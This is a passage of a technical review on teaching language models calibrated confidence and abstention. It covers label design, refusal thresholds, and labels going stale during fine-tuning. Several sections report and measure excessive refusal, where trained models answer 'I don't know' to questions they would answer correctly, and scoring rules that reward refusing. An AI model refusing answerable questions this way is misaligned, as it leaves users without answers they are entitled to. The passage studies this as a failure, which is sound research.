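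In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on several kinds of label. One version followed *SaySelf* and used only right replies, with each label based on the size of the reply's cluster. Its labels covered the whole scale, and 22% of them were 0.1 or lower, but its AUROC on mathematics was only 0.577. The version with CalibSFT's labels and both right and wrong replies reached 0.797. A wide range of labels may therefore not be enough if all the replies are right. But the *SaySelf* version also trained for half as many steps, and cluster size may be a poor guide to accuracy for mathematical solutions, so the lack of wrong replies may explain only part of the gap.

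### Thinning out the most common labels

One label can dominate a training set even if nobody filters out wrong answers. Models often give the same answer in all ten samples, so a random set of questions contains many examples with the highest agreement score. Steyvers and colleagues therefore removed questions, mostly those with perfect agreement, until the most common score was no more than 20% more frequent than the second most common.

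The earlier table of 540 invented questions illustrates the effect. It has 200 questions with a score of 1, of which 170 are right, and 100 questions at each of the next two scores. Keeping a random 120 of the 200 satisfies the rule. On average, 102 of these will be right, so accuracy at a score of 1 stays at 0.85. In general, if r of n questions with the same score are right and the researcher keeps a random share k of them, the expected accuracy is

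kr / kn = r / n

The label for that score is therefore still correct. The average label isn't preserved, because it depends on how many questions have each score:

average label = Σₛ kₛ nₛ a(s) / Σₛ kₛ nₛ

Here nₛ is the number of questions with score s, kₛ is the share kept and a(s) is their accuracy. In the example, the average falls from 0.55 (297/540) to 0.50 (229/460).

This shift does no harm if the model can tell which questions have which label, since it can then learn the correct label for each. If it can't, it may learn the average label instead. Suppose 80% of a group of similar questions have a label of 90% and the rest have a label of 30%, so the average is 78%. If the researcher keeps only a quarter of the first kind and all of the second, both kinds become equally common and the average falls to 60%. A model that learned this average would be 18 points underconfident on the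 original mix.

On the real data, the shift was much larger for GPT-4.1-mini, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was large only on TriviaQA. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer in the full question sets and in the thinned test sets of Steyvers and colleagues.

| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini: full set | GPT-4.1-mini: thinned | Llama 3.1 70B: full set | Llama 3.1 70B: thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
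| MMLU-PRO | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

If GPT-4.1-mini had learned only the average label for TriviaQA, it would state about 56% confidence on questions that it gets right 84% of the time. The real model can tell many of the questions apart, so its error should be smaller. Its low ECE in the tests doesn't show how well calibrated it is on the original mix of questions, because the researchers thinned the training and test questions in the same way. Anyone who rebalances the training data should therefore test the model on the mix of questions that users ask.

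One possible correction is to weight each remaining example by 1/kₛ in the loss. In the invented example, each of the 120 questions with perfect agreement would count as 200/120, or 1.67, questions. This restores the original average, but it also makes the most common label dominant again, which removes much of the benefit of thinning.

### Equal numbers of every label

CalibSFT takes rebalancing further by using equal numbers of every label. Before this step, 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues trained with and without balancing, then tested both versions on new questions from the same mathematics collection. Balancing cut the share of stated confidences at the extremes from 76% to 14% and had little effect on calibration error.

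That test was unlikely to reveal a shift in average confidence. Wrong replies have labels from 0 to 0.49 and right ones have labels from 0.51 to 1, so the balanced set has an average label of 0.50. The model's accuracy on the test questions was about 61%, which is not far from that average. The results on individual question sets, from easiest to hardest, are more informative:

| Question set | Accuracy before CalibSFT | ECE before | ECE after |
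|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| New questions from the training collection | 61.0% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 20.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

On GSM8K, calibration became much worse. Only about 5% of the model's answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of the calibration error of 0.31, and the rest must be underconfidence. Shifting confidence towards the middle of the scale would cause underconfidence on easy questions while improving calibration on hard ones, where the model had been far too confident. The mixed labels may also have contributed, so balancing isn't necessarily the whole cause. Reinforcement learning with the Brier-based reward later reduced the ECE on GSM8K to 0.03, but a developer who stopped after SFT would have had a model that was underconfident on easy questions.

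### Selecting by correctness

Random thinning preserves accuracy at each score because it removes right and wrong answers at the same rate, but selecting answers by whether they are right does not preserve it. For their comparison of label types, Wang and colleagues chose 300 questions at each sampled accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept one right and one wrong reply to each, so half of the replies were right at every level. If the label is the question's sampled accuracy, replies labelled 10% and 90% are both right half the time.

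Each label was still a correct estimate for its question, but as confidences in these particular replies, the labels had an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.317, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. CalibSFT's labels had a Brier score of 0.079 on the same replies because they include each reply's outcome, so they had an advantage from the start. The gap was much smaller after training. On mathematics, the model trained on sampled accuracy had a Brier score of 0.192 and an AUROC of 0.735, and the one trained on CalibSFT's labels had 0.177 and 0.797.

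Selecting questions by correctness can also distort the conversion from agreement to accuracy. In the invented table, 32 of the 100 questions with a score of 0.8 have correct answers. If the researcher drops the other 68 before building the table, the label for that score becomes 100% instead of 32%. The researcher therefore has to build the table from the full set of graded questions.

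## Cutting sampled accuracy into known and unknown for abstention training

Instead of stating 30% confidence, a model can say "I don't know". Abstention training teaches this with SFT on a mix of answers and refusals, and sampled accuracy decides which questions get which:

1. Sample N answers to each question and compute the sampled accuracy p̂.
2. Choose a threshold τ.
3. If p̂ is at least τ, call the question known and use a right answer as the target reply.
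4. If p̂ is below τ, call the question unknown and use a fixed refusal as the target reply.
5. Fine-tune the model on all the questions.

No training example contains a wrong answer, because a refusal takes its place. But a question that the model answers correctly in four of ten samples can get the same label as one it never answers correctly.

### Three early designs

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) took only one answer per question. If it matched the reference answer, the training example ended with "I am sure", and otherwise with "I am unsure". Both kinds of example contained the reference answer, so the "unsure" ones also train the model to give answers it didn't know. A variant that needs no grading drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure.

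Average precision is high when a model's most confident answers are right. On MMLU subjects that weren't in the training data, LLaMA-13B had an average precision of 77.4 with these labels and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B did worse with the labels on one of its four tests. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the 13B model refused 96% to 98%, but a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

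In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and labelled the question unknown only if none was right. After training on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, Llama 2 13B refused 48% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 10% of those it had previously got right. They also trained a copy on reference answers in place of refusals. On easy questions, all of which the original model got right, this copy scored 87.7% and the model trained on refusals scored 95.9%. R-Tuning's "unsure" examples might lower accuracy in a similar way.

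Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, by contrast, counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. Under this rule, 45% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as known for Llama 2 7B.

| Design | Samples | Known if | Target reply for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The answer is right | Reference answer, then "I am unsure" |
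| Zhang and colleagues, variant | 10 | Entropy is in the lower half | Reference answer, then "I am unsure" |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | At least 1 is right | "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | All 10 are right | "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge", followed by a statement of uncertainty |

After training, the model in the last design answered 28.6% of all test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It refused the other 65.4%, although only 55% were unknown. When it answered, it was right 83% of the time, but it refused 43% of the known questions.

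Cheng and colleagues mainly judge models by a "truthful rate", the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or, if they are unknown, refuses to answer. Their model scored 74.8%, compared with 66.9% for the original model with a prompt that allowed it to refuse. This measure favours refusal when many questions are unknown. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, 75.4% of the questions were unknown, so a model that always refused would have scored 75.4%, compared with 72.3% for the best of their trained models. They found that the truthful rate rises with the threshold, but a higher threshold also raises the score for refusing every question.

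The labels have to come from the model that will be trained. Llama 2 7B refused 81% of the questions it knew when Cheng and colleagues trained it on labels made for Baichuan2, another 7-billion-parameter model. This was partly because Baichuan2's labels contained more refusals.

### How often ten samples give the wrong label

Ten samples measure accuracy only roughly, so a question near the threshold can fall on either side by chance. If the model's true accuracy on a question is p, the probability of k right answers among ten independent samples is

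Pr(k) = C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of ten. The table gives the resulting chance that a question counts as known under three rules.

| True accuracy | At least 1 right | At least 5 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 83% | 1% |
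| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Under the middle rule, a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time counts as known 37% of the time. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues use, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time counts as unknown 35% of the time. Under the strictest rule, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time counts as unknown 65% of the time, and a single false rejection by the grader is enough to turn a known question into an unknown one.

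With 10 samples, a question has an even chance of counting as known when its accuracy is about 0.07 under the "at least 1" rule, 0.45 under "at least 5" and 0.93 under "all 10". If the researcher keeps the cutoff at half, more samples help the middle rule separate questions above and below the cutoff more reliably. With 100 samples, a question with an accuracy of 0.4 counts as known only about 3% of the time. The other two rules become more extreme, because one right or one wrong answer in 100 decides the label. Their even-chance accuracies move to 0.007 and 0.993.

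Mislabelling also depends on how the model's true accuracies are distributed. If most questions have either ten right answers or none, as in Cacioli's data, few questions lie near a threshold in the middle, but many lie near the cutoffs set by the "at least 1" and "all 10" rules.

Multiple-choice questions need a higher threshold than open-ended ones. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a threshold of "at least 1 right" marks its guesses as known 94% of the time.

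### Deriving the threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

None of these rules follows from what a mistake costs the user. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · c = (1 + c)p − c

This is above 0, and answering is therefore better than abstaining, when

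p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

Solving the formula for c gives the penalty for a wrong answer that a threshold t implies, c = t/(1 − t). Using the even-chance points above, Yang and colleagues' rule suits a user who loses about 0.07 points for a wrong answer, and Cheng and colleagues' rule suits one who loses about 14. Both groups used ten samples from Llama 2 models on TriviaQA, yet their definitions of "known" imply penalties that differ by a factor of almost 200.

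The formula also gives the average loss from mislabelling. If t is the right threshold, c/(1 + c), a wrong decision on a question with an accuracy of p loses (1 + c) · |p − t| points on average. At c = 1, answering a question with an accuracy of 0.4 loses 0.2 points, so mislabelling it 37% of the time loses at most about 0.07 points per question. At c = 9, refusing a question with an accuracy of 0.95 loses 0.5 points, and the "all 10" rule mislabels such questions 40% of the time.

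### How similar questions with opposite labels cause excessive refusal

Suppose a model correctly names the winner of one football World Cup in all ten samples, and the winner of the next in nine of ten. Under the "all 10" rule, the target reply is an answer for the first question and a refusal for the second, though the questions are nearly the same and the model knows both answers well.

Suppose the model can't tell a group of such questions apart and has a true accuracy of 0.9 on each. The "all 10" rule assigns a refusal target to 65% of them. SFT reproduces this mix, so greedy decoding refuses them all, even though the model would have answered 90% of them correctly. This could explain much of the excessive refusal that Cheng and colleagues found.

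Greedy decoding can produce a refusal even when refusals are in the minority, because every refusal starts with the same words while answers differ. For example, if the refusal has a probability of 0.4 and three answers that begin with different tokens have 0.2 each, greedy decoding picks the refusal.

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how common such conflicts are. They represented each question by the model's internal activations and counted the share of unknown questions that had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.97) among the known ones. The share was substantial for both models they tested, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They argue that correctness can change abruptly between two similar questions, while the model's certainty changes gradually.

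To address this, they select questions by certainty as well as correctness, keeping the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown questions on which it is least certain. This removes many conflicting pairs, but it also removes the questions that the model answers incorrectly with high certainty. The remaining refusal examples are mainly questions on which the model's guesses were scattered, so a model trained on them may not learn to refuse when it is consistently wrong.

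On MMLU, the filter changed the results for Llama 3 8B as follows:

| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Labels filtered by certainty | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% |

The filter almost doubled the number of refusals. Compared with the unfiltered labels, it led to 6.4 fewer right answers and 6.3 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right one does good.

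Zhu and colleagues count this as an improvement because of how they score models. They take the share of right answers and subtract the share of wrong answers multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. This is the expected score from the cost formula, with c set to that ratio. The penalty for a mistake is therefore larger on question sets where the original model did better. For Llama 3 8B, c is about 2.0 on MMLU and 0.7 on Natural Questions. By this score, the filter helped in six of eight comparisons but hurt Llama 3 8B on both sets of open-ended questions.

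Other causes probably added to the refusals in these experiments. The training sets had four refusals for every answer. Zhu and colleagues graded open-ended questions by exact match, which probably rejected some correct answers and so labeled some known questions as unknown. They also attribute refusals to knowledge that changes during training.

Later methods change how examples are weighted or where their labels come from. *GRAIT* (2025) weights each refusal example in the loss using its gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model. The weight is higher if the gradient resembles the average gradient for refusing unknown questions, and lower if it resembles the average for refusing known ones. To reduce both excessive refusal and invented answers, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs instead of dividing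 questions by correctness.

Some refusals come from the prompt rather than from training labels. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false questions. Three models abstained on 34.5% of them, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, so uncertainty can't explain all of these abstentions. If a researcher samples with a prompt that offers such an option, abstentions lower sampled accuracy and can cause known questions to be labeled unknown.

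### Why one trained threshold can't suit every user

Someone brainstorming quiz answers might accept a 40% chance of being right, while someone checking a drug dose might want 99%. A model trained with a single threshold refuses the same questions for both. The table illustrates this problem with the MMLU results above, giving the points each version of Llama 3 8B would earn per 100 questions under three different penalties for wrong answers.

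| Cost of a wrong answer | No training | Labels from correctness alone | Labels filtered by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **63.5** | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.3 | **53.1** | 49.9 |
| 3 | −32.5 | −0.9 | **11.6** |

Each version is best for one of the three users. The refusals don't help a user adjust, because "I don't know" could mean the model had a 5% or an 85% chance of being right.

One solution is to put the threshold in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues labelled the same questions with ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and trained one model on all ten versions, with a number in each prompt indicating the threshold. For a question with seven right answers in ten, the target is an answer at the seven lower thresholds and a refusal at the three higher ones, so the ten versions together preserve its sampled accuracy. The model had a higher truthful rate than separately trained models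 at every threshold the researchers compared.

A prompt can also state directly how answers will be scored. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests whether open models follow such rules. Some of its prompts give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.5, 0.75 or 0.8, respectively. Others give partial credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores 0.75, the threshold is again 0.75. To follow any of these rules, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, which graded confidence labels are meant to teach.

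*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model with one special token before every refusal and another before every normal reply. A developer can then change how readily the model refuses by adjusting the cutoff for the refusal token, without retraining the model or changing the prompt.

How useful this control is for knowledge questions depends on how the researcher made the labels. Under the "at least 1 right" rule, questions with true accuracies of 0.6 and 0.99 both almost always count as known, so an ideally trained model gives the refusal token a probability near 0 on both. No cutoff can separate them for a user who needs 90% certainty. If the researcher instead labels each sample separately and replaces every wrong answer with a refusal, the ideal probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01, and the developer can choose a cutoff for whatever level of certainty the user needs.

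A model's refusals follow an implicit threshold even when no one deliberately chose one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimates this threshold by fitting a logistic curve that predicts abstention from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. A developer could use the same method to check whether a model learned the threshold its labels were meant to teach.

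### Binary labels or graded confidence

Yang and colleagues directly compared the binary labels with two graded versions that used the same threshold and training questions. In the graded versions, unknown questions still got a refusal, but each right answer began with its sampled accuracy, either as a number ("I'm about 90% confident") or as a phrase ("I'm fairly confident"). In a fourth version, each of the ten samples became its own training example, with a refusal in place of every wrong answer.

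They tested the models on TriviaQA and two other question sets. One asks who wrote certain scientific papers from 2023, which the model couldn't know. The other has easy questions that the model wrote itself and answered correctly before training. The table gives refusal rates in percent. "Missed questions" leaves out those that the trained model now gets right.

| Labels | TriviaQA: missed questions | TriviaQA: questions it had got right | Unknowable questions | Easy questions |
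|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 47.7 | 9.9 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Graded, numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| Graded, phrases | 58.9 | 10.7 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| One label per sample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

With graded labels, the model refused far more of the unknowable questions and fewer of the easy ones. Unnecessary refusals rose slightly on TriviaQA, which seems acceptable given these gains. This is good evidence that information about accuracy above the threshold helps a model learn when to refuse. But the formats also differ, because every graded reply begins with a statement of the model's confidence, and that statement might help regardless of the number in it. Yang and colleagues also didn't test whether the stated confidences were calibrated.

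The result for one label per sample is harder to interpret because this version has an effective accuracy threshold of about 0.5, while the other versions use 0.1. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, about seven of the question's ten examples are refusals, so greedy decoding should refuse. The higher threshold alone would produce more refusals.

An experiment on MMLU fits this explanation. After training only on TriviaQA, the models hardly ever refused multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues then added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 TriviaQA training questions. The model with one label per sample refused 79% of the questions it would have missed, but also 45% of those it had got right. The model with graded phrases refused 15% and 5%, respectively. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is well below 0.5 but above 0.1.

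Binary labels still have advantages. A refusal protects users who would ignore "30% confident" and act on the answer anyway. Binary labels can also take little compute to make, since R-Tuning needs only one answer per question. And if a model's samples for a question are nearly always all right or all wrong, a threshold in the middle discards little information.

Graded labels are the better default when the penalty for a wrong answer varies between users or isn't known in advance. A sampling error changes a graded label by a few points, but with known/unknown labels it can replace an answer near the threshold with a refusal. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to "sure" and "unsure" as a limitation and suggest that a number would be more accurate. A developer can also turn stated confidence into refusals later by hiding every answer whose confidence is below c/(1 + c), but can't recover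 a probability from "I don't know". This works well only if the stated confidence is calibrated, especially near the threshold.

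## When fine-tuning makes the labels out of date

Confidence percentages and refusals made from sampled answers describe the model before fine-tuning. Training the model to state them also changes its weights, and therefore its answers, so a label can become stale, meaning that it was right when the researcher made it but is wrong by the time the model has learned it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in three of ten samples, and the training example contains that answer with the label "30% confident". After training, the model might give the right answer nine times in ten and still state 30% confidence, because it learned both the answer and the label from the same example.

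The verdict on a particular answer can't go out of date, because Canberra is the capital of Australia whichever model gives the answer. Sampled accuracy goes out of date as soon as the model's mix of answers changes. Converted agreement can go out of date because the question's agreement score changes, or because the accuracy of answers with a given score changes, which makes the whole lookup table out of date.

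### What a fall of seven points does

A set of labels might average 57% because the model was right 57% of the time when the researcher made them. If training then lowers the model's accuracy to 50%, it will be overconfident by 7 percentage points on average, even if it learns every label perfectly. Its ECE will be at least 0.07 and can be much higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but not in ECE.

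Let dᵢ be the label on question i minus the model's new chance of being right. Stating the stale labels adds the average of dᵢ² to the Brier score, and this average has two parts:

(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ² = d̄² + Var(d)

The first part is the square of the average error. The second is the variance of the errors across questions, which comparing averages can't reveal.

| What training does to accuracy | Average label | New average accuracy | Added to the Brier score |
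|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 7 points on every question | 57% | 50% | 0.005 |
| Lowers it by 70 points on a tenth of the questions | 57% | 50% | 0.049 |
| Lowers it by 30 points on half and raises it by 30 on the other half | 57% | 57% | 0.090 |

The last row has the worst labels, although the average hasn't changed. If half of the questions were labeled 84% and the other half 30%, the model is now right on 54% of the first half and 60% of the second, so the labels rank the two halves in the wrong order.

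In Cacioli's unfiltered training, the model's average confidence ended up almost equal to its new, lower accuracy, although its stated confidences of 5% and 95% were both far too extreme.

### New facts learned and old facts lost

Training on a right answer that the model didn't know can teach it a new fact, which makes the fact's old label too low. It can also make the model less accurate on facts it already knew, which makes their labels too high. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured both effects on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

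They used short questions about facts in Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. To grade the model's knowledge of each fact, they put the question to it under ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. Every prompt produced one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

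- Highly known: the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts.
- Maybe known: the greedy answer is right under some of the prompts.
- Weakly known: the greedy answer is never right, but at least one of the samples is.
- Unknown: no answer is right.

About 36% of the questions were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size, each from a single category, with the reference answer as the target. They tested each model on new questions, both at the point where it did best on a development set (usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data) and after 50 passes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

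| Test questions | Trained on highly known, 50 passes | Trained on unknown, best point | Trained on unknown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.4 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | 58.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | 8.5 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| All | 40.0 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

A highly known question would have had a label close to 100%. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, that label would be more than 40 points too high. Labels on weakly known questions would be slightly too low.

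Most of the damage came late, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When it performed best, it had learned most of the known examples in mixed training sets but only a few of the unknown ones. Confidence training often lasts only a few passes, so these results don't imply that it usually does this much damage.

Half-known facts may matter more in short runs. At the best point in training, a model trained on "maybe known" questions answered 69.9% of new questions in that category correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known ones. The choice of training questions can therefore change accuracy by about ten points on the questions that get intermediate labels, even when the training set has no unknown facts.

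Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented some of the drop in accuracy. When half the training facts were known and half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With refusals in place of the unknown answers, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%. But the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so correct answers still fell from about 36 to 34 per hundred questions.

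Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same losses in open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A copy's accuracy stayed stable when it was trained only on known facts, ending at 95.8%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

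They trace the loss to interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million of them. Accuracy can also fall while agreement rises. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If that makes a model repeat the same wrong answer, a lookup table made before training will overstate its accuracy.

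These losses are a risk mainly for methods that train on reference answers the model never produced, as R-Tuning does in its "unsure" examples. Methods that train on the model's own samples introduce few new facts, though they can still reinforce its mistakes.

### A new way of answering

Training can also change accuracy by altering how the model answers, without adding or removing knowledge. A base model may ramble or miss the expected format, so labels measured on it can be too low once it learns to answer properly.

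Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Its accuracy on a set of held-out facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% afterwards. The highest accuracy in any of their runs was 86.9%, so the net loss of 2.5 points probably combines a gain of several points from learning to answer in the right format with a larger loss from forgetting. The gain and the loss may affect different questions.

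Zhu and colleagues studied the problem in refusal training, where they call it "dynamic conflict". A question that the model couldn't answer at first may become answerable during training, while its target remains "I don't know". To find such questions, they used rehearsal training, a trial run before the real one:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on every question.
2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with high certainty.
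3. Measure accuracy on every question again.
4. Drop low-accuracy questions from the refusal examples unless their accuracy fell.

The rehearsal set contained almost nothing new to the model, so any change on other questions should come mainly from how the model uses what it already knows. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, accuracy rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, it rose on only 12% of such questions, or 22.5% with a rehearsal set of 8,000 questions.

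The MMLU figure makes the change look larger than it is, because accuracy there means the probability of the correct option, and any increase counts, however small. By the same measure, accuracy rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above. Training would produce this pattern if it simply made the model's probabilities less extreme, raising low values and lowering high ones. On TriviaQA, each accuracy estimate came from ten samples, so some of the increases must be due to chance.

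The results of Zhu and colleagues' certainty filter don't support the claim that stale labels cause excessive refusal. The filter was supposed to prevent unnecessary refusals. Zhu and colleagues compared it with labels based on correctness alone, using two models and four question sets. The filter improved their combined score in six of the eight cases, but the models refused more often and gave fewer right answers in all eight.

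One reason could be that the rule in the fourth step also drops questions whose accuracy didn't change. If a model gets none of ten samples right, its accuracy can't fall, so the rule removes the questions the model most clearly can't answer. On open-ended sets, the remaining refusal examples would all be questions the model sometimes got right. A better rule would drop a question only if its accuracy rises by more than sampling error.

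### How stale labels spread to unfamiliar questions

A stale label can affect questions outside the training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns one default response for questions it knows nothing about. This default is the distribution of responses P that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples:

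P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target for unfamiliar example i. Under SFT, the default is the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples, for the same reason that SFT reproduces the mix of labels in a group of questions the model can't tell apart.

To test this, they fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on two sets of MMLU questions. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses became more evenly spread over the four letters, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

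In one TriviaQA experiment, a question's unfamiliarity was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples. A model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions also said it more often on unfamiliar test questions. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random training questions instead, how often the model said it no longer depended on familiarity.

In the experiment closest to confidence training, Kang and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given answer is right. The models predicted "right" for unfamiliar test questions if all the unfamiliar training examples contained right answers, and "wrong" if they all contained wrong answers. The experiment didn't test written percentages, but the same mechanism would make labels on unfamiliar examples especially important. If those labels are 10% and the model's accuracy on such questions rises to 25% during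 training, it may still state 10% for every unfamiliar question users ask.

### Whether confidence scores survive fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how fine-tuning changes confidence scores computed from a model's probabilities or from the consistency of its outputs. Many labels are made from scores of this kind, though the paper didn't test written confidence. It covered six models, three tasks (translation, questions about passages and school mathematics) and twelve scores, or 216 combinations.

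It judged each score by how well the score orders outputs by quality, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is random. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined here. After fine-tuning, the ordering got worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

Much of the change seems to come from first learning the task. Between the end of the first pass over the data and the end of training, only two of the study's declines were significant. That fits the early effect of format in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments and suggests measuring labels on a model that already answers in the final format.

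The nearly even split between better and worse may be an artefact. For one small model answering questions about passages, the ordering by average token probability improved by 0.626 and the ordering by average token entropy worsened by 0.638. Other combinations also show nearly equal and opposite changes. High entropy means low confidence, so this would happen if the study didn't reverse the entropy scores before testing them. The same problem could affect its finding that consistency scores become too low after training, because that finding is based on the variance between outputs, which also rises as confidence falls.

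Average token probability tended to rise with training whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about passages, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test questions, and the reverse happened on 12%. Thresholds and lookup tables based on the original model's probabilities could therefore be too optimistic after fine-tuning.

### Ways to keep labels current

Researchers can try to stop the answers from changing, measure the labels later, or do without stored labels. "Tested" below means that someone has trained models this way, not necessarily that they showed it prevents stale labels.

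| Remedy | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the confidence tokens | Doesn't teach better answers | Yes |
| Turn on a separate adapter only for the confidence | Switching weights in the middle of a reply | Only proposed in this form |
| Penalize changes to the model's answers | Running a second copy of the model during training | Yes, for keeping facts |
| Train the answers first and label afterwards | A second training stage | Yes, with reinforcement learning |
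| Relabel in rounds | Sampling and grading again in every round | Yes, for shortening reasoning |
| Score fresh answers during reinforcement learning | New replies throughout training | Yes |

Masking the answer tokens doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same. When Wang and colleagues masked wrong answers, average accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, but the average doesn't show how much accuracy changed on individual questions. Xi and colleagues replace only the confidence numbers in the model's own replies, which keeps the training text close to what the model would write anyway.

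An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer can train while leaving the original model unchanged. If the system turns the adapter off while the model answers and on while it states its confidence, the answers come from the original model, which is the one the labels describe. This takes extra computation each time the system runs, because it has to process the question and answer again with the adapter on.

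An adapter that is always on doesn't give this protection, and accuracy still fell when Cacioli trained one. Kaplan and colleagues tried adapters of several sizes, along with other limits on how far the weights could move. Accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

They had more success with self-distillation, which limits changes in the model's output instead of its weights. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and kept a frozen copy as a teacher. They then continued training with the loss

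L = L_task + λ · L_distill

where L_distill measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

For confidence training, it would make sense to apply the penalty only to the answer, since the training is meant to change the confidence. The researcher could also make the labels from the teacher, which can already produce the format. Both ideas are untested extensions of Kaplan and colleagues' method.

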